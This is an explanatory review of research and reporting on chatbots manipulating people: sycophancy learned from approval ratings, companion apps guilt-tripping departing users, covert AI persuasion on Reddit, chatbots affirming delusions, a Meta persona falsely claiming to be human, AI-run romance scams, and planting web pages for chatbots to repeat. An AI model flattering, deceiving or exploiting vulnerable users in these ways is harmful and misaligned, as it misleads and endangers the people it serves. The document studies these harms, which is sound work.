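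When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is poor evidence of an intention to manipulate. On Klenk's account, the replies can be manipulative without such an intention, because training gave them the function of winning approval rather than helping users see their reasons.

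All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with the enjoyable first cigarette is unrealistic. They reply that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers, which seems likely. But the chatbot must also be able to identify those users, and real people don't come with a description of their weaknesses, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may gradually build one.

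*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, from November 2026, tests what happens when the chatbot can't tell types of user apart. Its experiments reproduced the targeting when the user's type was visible. When the type was hidden, the chatbot became readier to endorse everyone, including people who were at fault in a dispute and people who had explicitly asked not to be humoured. It could still distinguish those at fault from those who weren't. In the example of the 1,000 users, hiding their types would protect the 20 as long as most users preferred honesty. If 600 preferred to hear that they were right, the chatbot would earn more approval by telling everyone they were right.

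Training on real users' reactions has so far produced milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers rewarded a model for replies likely to earn a "Love" reaction. The model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and under the strongest version of the training the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot already in public use whose developers decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-ups, partly because people tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so the training would reward flattery. The developers still use the predictions to help rank candidate replies.

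These developers found that a chatbot had learned to express empty affection, and they found nothing comparable to encouraging drug use. But they looked at averages over all users, where targeted manipulation would be hardest to see. To find it, they would have to compare how the same chatbot treats different people.

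## Records of real conversations and individual cases

Researchers have to study ordinary use to learn how chatbots affect people's beliefs and family relationships, because simulated users have neither. Much of this use leaves written records, which show how people talk to a chatbot about things that matter to them when nobody is paying them to. The records usually lack a comparison group, so they rarely show what the same people would have believed or done without the chatbot.

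### One week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the University of Toronto. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated and summarised the conversations.

The researchers asked whether a conversation could "disempower" the user, rather than looking for manipulation as such. By this they meant that her beliefs about reality become less accurate, her value judgements stop being her own, or her actions no longer fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first when she cares more about wildlife, or draft a public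 comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what she did next, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message she had sent.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
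|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.048 per cent |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the chatbot | 0.018 per cent |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of distortion were rarer. A chatbot service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily if its rate were the same as Claude's. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

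Claude often confirmed a suspicion that the user brought to it, sometimes in capital letters, and the user then built on the confirmation. It rarely invented the false belief itself. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, and as Osler points out, a chatbot knows only what the user tells it about that. Other users asked for messages to send to partners or relatives and appeared to send them word for word. A few came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

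Much of this isn't manipulation by any usual definition. An assistant that writes a break-up message on request is doing what the user asked, even if she would have done better to write it herself. The method would also miss much real manipulation. If the sleepless customer's conversation had been in the sample, it would have looked like an ordinary question about supplements, and she probably wouldn't have come back to say she woke up groggy.

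Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as precise. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "severe" and "moderate" count as agreement. If a model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, those errors alone would produce the whole figure. But actual harm is probably undercounted, because it appears only if the user mentions it in the same conversation.

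The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, presumably because many had noticed by then and said so.

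Williams and colleagues worried about this pattern when they trained a chatbot on simulated approval. However, a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training did not favor such replies as users did. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, the share of such answers changed little. Training with that model would therefore not teach Claude to disempower people or to stop doing so.

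Among the conversations that users rated, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, since the share also rose within those subjects. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

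### Saying goodbye to a companion

Unlike Claude, which is sold mainly as an assistant, companion apps are sold as relationships, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users want to leave, which is when their interests and the company's most plainly diverge. Users said goodbye in 12 per cent of logged conversations with one chatbot and 23 per cent with another, and did so more often in longer conversations.

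The researchers then ran 200 simulated goodbyes with each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user there. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The most common appeal suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used an emotional appeal.

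De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that the appeals reflect what an app is designed for. That seems likely, but on some apps the researchers were talking to popular characters. Users write the characters on Character.AI, so some may be possessive because a user wanted them to be. The company still decides whether its characters may behave this way when someone tries to leave.

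In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 American adults talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
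|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people in the conversation longer. Some stayed out of curiosity and others to object, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. The promise of "one more thing" held people longest and made them no more likely to quit the app. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would therefore learn to stop pleading with users to stay but keep hinting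 that it had something more to tell them.

The comparison probably makes the teasing look more effective than it is, though. A neutral goodbye ends a conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" almost forces the reply "What is it?", whoever says it. A harmless question would have been a fairer comparison. The teasing also added little more than a minute to a single session, and nobody checked whether people used the companion more in the following weeks.

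Interviews suggest that a well-timed appeal from a companion app can have a lasting effect. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a woman describes deciding to delete her app after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said their farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Other users said that their companions tried to intensify the relationship, and one said hers became romantic after the companion wrote an essay about something they had been discussing. These are users' recollections, and people whose companions didn't try to keep them would have less to tell an interviewer.

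Chatbots differ in how they respond to users who are lonely, grieving or in crisis. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses about 47,000 turns from real conversation logs to estimate how likely each chatbot was to respond in a particular way, given the user's state at the time. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika kept asking questions and staying present, and Character.AI used a mix of strategies. Replika's approach might comfort a lonely person or keep her from calling a friend, and we can't tell which from the pattern of replies alone.

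Chatbots may be becoming more intimate. Martin Hilbert and five students at the University of California, Davis, audited 59 chatbots for expressions of emotion and for self-disclosure, where a chatbot tells the user something about itself. Rates of both have been "skyrocketing", according to UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted*, which gives no figures. Hilbert thinks the purpose is to get more data from users. The increase could equally be a by-product of training on human ratings, if raters like warmth. The team did not measure how these messages affect users.

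### Hidden accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a notorious field test of AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. Without telling the forum's users, the researchers used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 comments written by language models. For some comments, they first used a model to infer the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Their system generated sixteen candidate replies each time, used a model to choose the best, and posted it after a random delay.

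The researchers told the moderators in March, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum's users in April. Users objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed bots, and that the researchers had profiled people without permission. They were particularly angry about the invented identities, which included trauma survivors and counsellors. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

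The draft reported that the accounts won deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. This result is hard to interpret. People who post on the forum have asked for counter-arguments, and they award deltas for various reasons, including courtesy. The AI posted the best of sixteen attempts, while human commenters include people typing a quick reply on a phone. Some of the posters may also have been bots. Because the researchers never published the full paper, others can't examine the analysis properly.

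For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a language model code 1,532 of the comments, which are public, for persuasive tactics. The account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality, in 43 per cent of them and appealed to first-hand experience in 65 per cent. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or reports. Some 93 per cent disagreed with or corrected the poster, though most of these also conceded something.

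Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for appeals to common errors of reasoning. The most frequent appeal, which they found in 44 per cent of comments, used a vivid case as evidence that something is common. Their abstract also lists confirmation bias among the most prevalent, but they found it in only 24 per cent.

Several of these tactics are common in ordinary debate, and the forum is meant for disagreement. Jaidka and Ahmed note that human commenters in earlier research claimed authority much less often, but those comments came from other threads. The archive also doesn't record which model wrote which comment, and the analysis doesn't connect tactics with deltas, so we can't tell from it whether any of the tactics worked.

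The claims of personal experience, by contrast, were false, because a language model has never worked as a counsellor or survived an assault. If the coding is roughly right, about two-thirds of the comments deceived readers about who was speaking. This deception matters even if it changed no one's mind, because people on the forum weigh testimony.

The different settings may explain why hidden persuasion worked in the Zurich study but barely changed anyone's views in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Every poster on r/ChangeMyView names a topic and asks to hear the other side, while the assistant in the eight-week experiment could only try to persuade people when its subject came up.

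### Delusions that a chatbot agreed with

Since 2025, journalists have described people who became convinced, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that they had made a great discovery or that somebody was persecuting them. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review that relies heavily on such reports, describes a typical course in which the user begins with practical tasks and moves on to personal questions, the chatbot agrees too readily, and each round of agreement strengthens the user's belief.

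*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. About 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

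These logs show, message by message, how a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but we can't use them to estimate how common this is, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions. We also don't know whether 80 per cent is unusual, because the study had no comparison group of healthy users, whose long conversations might be just as sycophantic.

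Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. The researchers leave open whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who are already attached both write more of them and talk for longer.

Doctors can add information missing from a chat log, such as the patient's medical history. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to a British emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected. He had slept about five hours in six nights and spent much of the time talking to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o.

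ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked whether he could become a billionaire by sharing his insights, it praised his "billion-pound brain". It played down the possibility that he was manic, even after he reached hospital, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

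Shah and Morrin consider drugs a likelier cause of his illness than ChatGPT. Just before the episode he had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. His recovery doesn't show which was the cause, because the hospital restricted his use of chatbots at the same time as it gave him medication, sleep and therapy. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT influenced his refusal of the antipsychotic. He accepted the drug when he was admitted, then refused it again during a later hospital stay, after his care plan had restricted chatbots.

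His own account is more useful for understanding how the chatbot gained its influence. AI had worked reliably for him at home and at work for several years, so he came to trust it. Later, he ignored his family, friends and doctors. This fits Mercier's point about earned trust, although he had come to trust the chatbot on quite different subjects.

Sometimes the illness clearly comes before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He improved only a little in six weeks of treatment, during which he went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The growing use may have been a symptom, since psychosis often makes people withdraw from others, but it could also have made things worse by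 replacing people who might have questioned his beliefs.

The chatbot's role is easier to trace in another published case, in which a patient became psychotic after taking bromide that a chatbot had reportedly suggested. Bromide is known to cause psychosis, so if the report is right, the chatbot contributed to the illness by giving bad advice, and it could do so without flattering him or agreeing with his delusions.

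Few figures exist on how often any of this happens. A review of psychiatrists' case notes found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any group that large would be ill anyway, so the estimate doesn't show how many people ChatGPT has made ill.

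There is little research on whether chatbots cause psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six are conceptual and one tests chatbots on simulated users. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large population and see whether people who start using chatbots heavily later develop psychosis more often than similar people who don't. They would also have to establish that the heavy use was not an early symptom.

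### An invitation to New York

A case can be better evidence of cause when the chatbot supplies something specific that the person then acts on. Reuters reported such a case in August 2025. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who was cognitively impaired after a stroke, had been exchanging flirtatious messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March he packed a suitcase and set off in the dark to catch a train, although his family tried to stop him. He fell near a car park on the way, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

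The family gave Reuters the messages, so there is little doubt about what the chatbot wrote. There is also little doubt that it prompted the journey, because he had no other reason to visit a woman who didn't exist. His death was an accident, but of a kind that was foreseeable once a company let its chatbot invite strangers to meet it, since the people most likely to accept are those least able to see that the invitation is false.

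Meta put a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages, but Reuters found that the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Even a notice that stayed in view might not have convinced the user, because the chatbot kept telling him that it was a real person. In an exercise study that UC Davis describes, researchers told every participant that a chatbot would send the reminders. Some still reported thinking that they had been texting with a real person, even though that chatbot was only meant to get them to walk more.

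## Who would manipulate users, and what they have done so far

Some people and organisations gain from steering users against their interests. Meta gained nothing when Thongbue Wongbandue set off for New York, and presumably nobody there wanted him to go. Feldman (2024) warned in *The Voice* that any organisation of even moderate means would soon be able to influence people one by one on an industrial scale. Fraudsters have gone furthest so far, partly because they can make money from a chatbot even if it rarely persuades anyone.

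An adversary also needs a way to reach people. Someone who wanted the sleepless customer to buy the fast supplement could run the shop's chatbot or pay the owner of a general chatbot to recommend the product. They could also message her while posing as a fellow insomniac, or plant glowing reviews where a chatbot would find them when she asked for advice.

### Scam compounds and fake dating apps

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks becoming someone's friend or lover, then recommends an investment that doesn't exist. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such scams, mostly trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found targets and won their trust by text message. Senior staff then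 took over to get the money.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, polish the tone and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Nobody described an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than a commercial model.

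One of those workers was Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whose bosses gave him four days to make each target fall in love with "Ella", a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Koorimannil chatted with more than 100 people at a time while supervisors patrolled with electric batons. His records list about 50,000 targets in one month, so most could have received only a few messages.

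Koorimannil used software built on American AI models. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that little-known companies sell scam compounds tools built on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tools let workers write in dozens of languages and let bosses spy on the workers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions*. The Associated Press (AP) found no evidence that the AI companies had broken the law. OpenAI banned three accounts after seeing the AP's findings, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

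Later cases involve more automation. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a Cambodian operation that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff wrote some messages with ChatGPT's help, and automated chatbots wrote others.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on fake dating apps. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps had talked to 25,000 people. The AI held the conversations, and iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026) reports that a human stepped in only briefly, to make the persona seem real. So at least one operation has automated most of the work that the trafficked workers did by hand.

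### Can an AI win trust as well as a person?

Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an AI that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent did so for the AI, compared with 18 per cent for the person. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

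The group was so small that those percentages amount to about ten people and four. The partners also recommended different apps, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's productivity app to the person's puzzle game. The human partners lacked the practice and the fear of punishment that a worker in a compound has. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most people who get a message from a stranger can ignore it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week without being caught, but weak evidence that it does so better than a professional.

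Some volunteers wondered whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. In a separate test, the researchers instructed three commercial models to pose as people and asked them 300 times whether they were AI. None of the replies disclosed it. When the volunteers learned at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It is also much easier to identify which of two partners is a machine than to suspect one without being told, as a scam victim would have to.

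These conversations are hard to police because they are friendly. Meta's filter for harmful messages caught 98 per cent of simulated tax scams, which relied on threats and urgency. It caught none of the simulated romance scams, whose early messages look like ordinary affection.

### What the police figures can show

The FBI's 2025 report on online crime was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts them at 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in total, so about 7 per cent of those losses had a confirmed link to AI.

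The FBI acknowledges that the real share could be higher. Victims mention AI in a complaint only if they noticed it, and nobody who fell for Ella could see the software behind her messages. But the AI-related losses include those from deepfake videos and phishing emails, so they don't show how much people lost through conversation with a chatbot.

Even the total for romance scams is uncertain. IC3, the FBI's complaints centre, recorded losses of $929 million for 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own reports, recorded $1.47 billion from more than 70,000 people, according to ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists. A scam that begins with romance and ends with a fake investment could be counted as either romance or investment fraud. Many victims also tell nobody. Allowing for this, the FTC estimated that fraud of all kinds could have cost American consumers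 as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026).

### How few successes a fraudster needs

Suppose a conversation costs a fraudster $0.50 and each victim loses $5,000. Ten thousand conversations cost $5,000, so he breaks even if one in 10,000 succeeds. The break-even rate is the cost of a conversation divided by the amount he takes from each victim. If he took $21,000, about the average loss in the reports to the FTC, he would break even with one success in 42,000 conversations.

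Real scams have other costs, such as fake profiles, a fake investment site, money laundering and the senior staff who take over at the end. Weeks of messages may also cost more than $0.50. But most workers in a scam compound are there to handle conversation, which is getting cheaper. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) found that in romance scams run in a simulated online environment, medium-sized open models, which anyone can download, cut costs by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. Very small models weren't capable enough, and the safety features of the leading commercial models held up.

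A year or two earlier, insiders had told Gressel and colleagues the opposite, that trafficked workers were cheaper than commercial models. Prices have changed since. If Francis and colleagues are right, the $0.50 conversation would have cost at least $5 with a human operator, who would have to succeed once in 1,000 attempts to break even. An AI could therefore be a tenth as persuasive as a trafficked worker and still earn the same return on the money spent. This makes it less important whether the AI in the WhatsApp experiment really outdid the humans.

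Cheaper conversations also make more people worth targeting. Operators in the compounds drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because each conversation takes up a worker's time. An AI can keep talking to them without using that time. At $0.50 per conversation, targeting people with only $500 to lose covers its cost if one in 1,000 gives in. Defenders can raise scammers' costs by having AI agents pose as victims and waste their time, but scammers may respond by automating how they screen targets.

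Political persuasion is much more demanding. In an election with a million voters, a candidate who trails by 20,000 votes has to switch slightly more than 10,000 people to win, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The table compares her campaign with a fraudster who has the same $500,000 budget, enough for a million conversations. All figures are illustrative.

| Share of conversations that succeed | What the fraudster takes | Votes the campaign switches |
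|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 (breaks even) | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | 10,000 (a tie) |

The campaign needs a success rate a hundred times higher than the fraudster's, and even then it only draws level. It must also talk to every voter in one place before a set date, while the other side tries to win them back. The fraudster can look for victims anywhere in the world and give up on anyone who seems to suspect him. Getting someone to part with $5,000 is surely harder than changing her vote, but the fraudster can fail far more often.

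A chatbot that argues openly may be able to persuade one in 100 people who have agreed to listen. Getting a million voters to listen is harder. Velez and colleagues, for example, found that their assistant rarely had an opening to bring up its subject.

The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about fraud from experiments. If a scam works on one person in 10,000, an experiment with 1,000 participants has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no victims. Most of the persuasion experiments report how much a group's views changed on average, which is what matters to a campaign, but a fraudster can make a living from victims so rare that they barely affect the average.

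### Companies that earn from the conversation

*AI has officially entered the dating scam business* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that some users of the fake dating apps lost money without investing in anything, by buying virtual coins to keep talking to personas that didn't exist. Established dating platforms can also earn money from conversations that may mislead users. ICIJ investigated platforms that work with marketing firms, which recruit models and employ "chat operators". The operators bring in revenue by building up the models' profiles and translating their love notes in real time. The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates.

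A company's incentives depend on how it charges users. If it sells coins or advertising, it earns more when users talk for longer. If it charges a flat subscription, it earns more when they talk less but keep subscribing, because long conversations cost it money. If each conversation cost $0.50, for example, 40 of them would use up a $20 monthly fee. Emotional attachment helps keep users both talking and subscribed, which may be why several companion apps respond to a goodbye with guilt or a teasing hint of something more to come. Outsiders can record these replies, but they can't see whether anyone at the company chose them to increase revenue.

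Companies can also make money from what a chatbot recommends. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT, it said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. Anthropic said it would keep ads out of Claude. OpenAI's promise not to let ads influence answers addresses the larger danger, because in the bookshop experiment the chatbot's sales talk mattered far more than where it listed the sponsored books. Users can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, but an auditor could run the kind of comparison Klenk proposes.

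A shop that runs its own chatbot has even more reason to steer people. The sleepless customer has already started the conversation, adding a hidden instruction costs the shop almost nothing, and each extra sale of the fast supplement is profit. Unlike a fraudster, the shop wants her to come back, which restrains it when customers can tell that they made a bad purchase, but much less when a groggy customer blames her bad night instead of the supplement.

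A shop can seek a profit without being its customer's adversary, because both gain if she buys something that suits her. Their interests conflict once she mentions the interview, because the supplement that earns the shop more is now the worse one for her. An ordinary business would let the chatbot tell her so and lose a few dollars. A shop that instructs the chatbot to push the fast supplement anyway is acting as her adversary in that conversation, even if it breaks no law.

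Some salespeople have always done this too. The description fits a salesperson who hides something the customer would want to know, but not one who praises her own product and answers questions about it honestly.

A company that never chose to manipulate anyone is harder to classify. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn from approval ratings alone to exploit a few vulnerable users, and a developer who looked only at averages might not notice. Calling that developer an adversary seems harsh at first, but it is accurate once someone has shown the company what its chatbot does and the company leaves it unchanged because it is profitable.

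### States, and the experts they invent

A government doesn't have to earn its money back, so it cares less about the cost of conversation than about reach. The best recent evidence is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), which describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work, and neither operation, as described publicly, centred on a chatbot that talked to the people it was meant to influence.

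The Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a supposed research centre through a fake persona and hired local people who apparently had no idea whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to help with forged documents and scripts for fake audio recordings.

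The operators said that in one scheme they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for Bandera's admirers.

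According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 on a 1-to-6 impact scale, higher than any it had disrupted before. The scale tracks how far a story spreads and who responds to it, so a high category doesn't mean that many people changed their minds. The decisive step in Peru was an old trick, a message from a fake email address. The operators sometimes took credit in their own reports for events they had nothing to do with, so those reports are unreliable evidence of their success.

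The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized. ChatGPT polished the articles and the pitches to editors. It also wrote batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. Some of the outlets had large audiences, but one, Daily Kos, hosted the articles in a section where anyone can post. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire.

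Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. AI gave these operators that ability, but editors still had to accept the articles and readers still had to find them. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

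Other operations have had similar or weaker results. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The institute put real researchers' names on work that wasn't theirs, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes the method as building something that looks credible and then using social media to send people to it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a Chinese operation about American data centres, which tried, among other things, to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. OpenAI found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully.

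A chatbot's refusal doesn't necessarily stop these campaigns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Related efforts continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch.

All of this evidence comes from what OpenAI can see of its own customers. It can't see what a state does with an open model on the state's own computers, and operators who asked ChatGPT to write reports on their secret work for their superiors may not be the most careful ones. A state that ran thousands of fake friends on a private model would not appear in OpenAI's reports. This is still only a fear, and the reports so far document no case of it.

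### Writing for chatbots to read

A propagandist can also influence chatbots that belong to someone else. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and all of them were trained largely on text from the web. If a propagandist fills enough websites with a false story, a chatbot may repeat it to users who would never have visited those sites. Users may also trust the story more because it comes from an apparently neutral assistant. Asking a second chatbot may not help if both draw on the same planted pages.

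The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year and seems to have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate, with 5 per cent of answers repeating disinformation and 8 per cent referring to a Pravda site.

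NewsGuard included leading questions and requests for help spreading the story, which probably explains part of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots mostly cited the network when reliable sources had written little on the subject. If so, flooding the web works poorly for well-covered events, such as a major battle, and better for obscure rumours that no newspaper has denied. It would also mean that chatbots can repeat propaganda even if nobody wrote it for them to find. Neither study measured whether users believed the answers.

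Seeding the web with pages for chatbots to draw on takes little effort because one page can affect everyone who asks a relevant question. That makes it attractive to sellers as well as states. If a few dozen flattering articles will lead a chatbot to promote a fast-acting sleep supplement, its maker doesn't have to persuade each insomniac individually.

### Extremist groups

Extremists want recruits, and sometimes violence. Jonas Kunst and colleagues published a model in 2026 of how AI could help to produce both. It has four stages, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026):

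- Exposure, when recommendation algorithms show people extreme material they may not have looked for.
- Reinforcement, when repeated and personalised material strengthens their new attitudes.
- Group integration, when they come to identify with an online community, some of whose members may be AI.
- Violence, which very few people reach.

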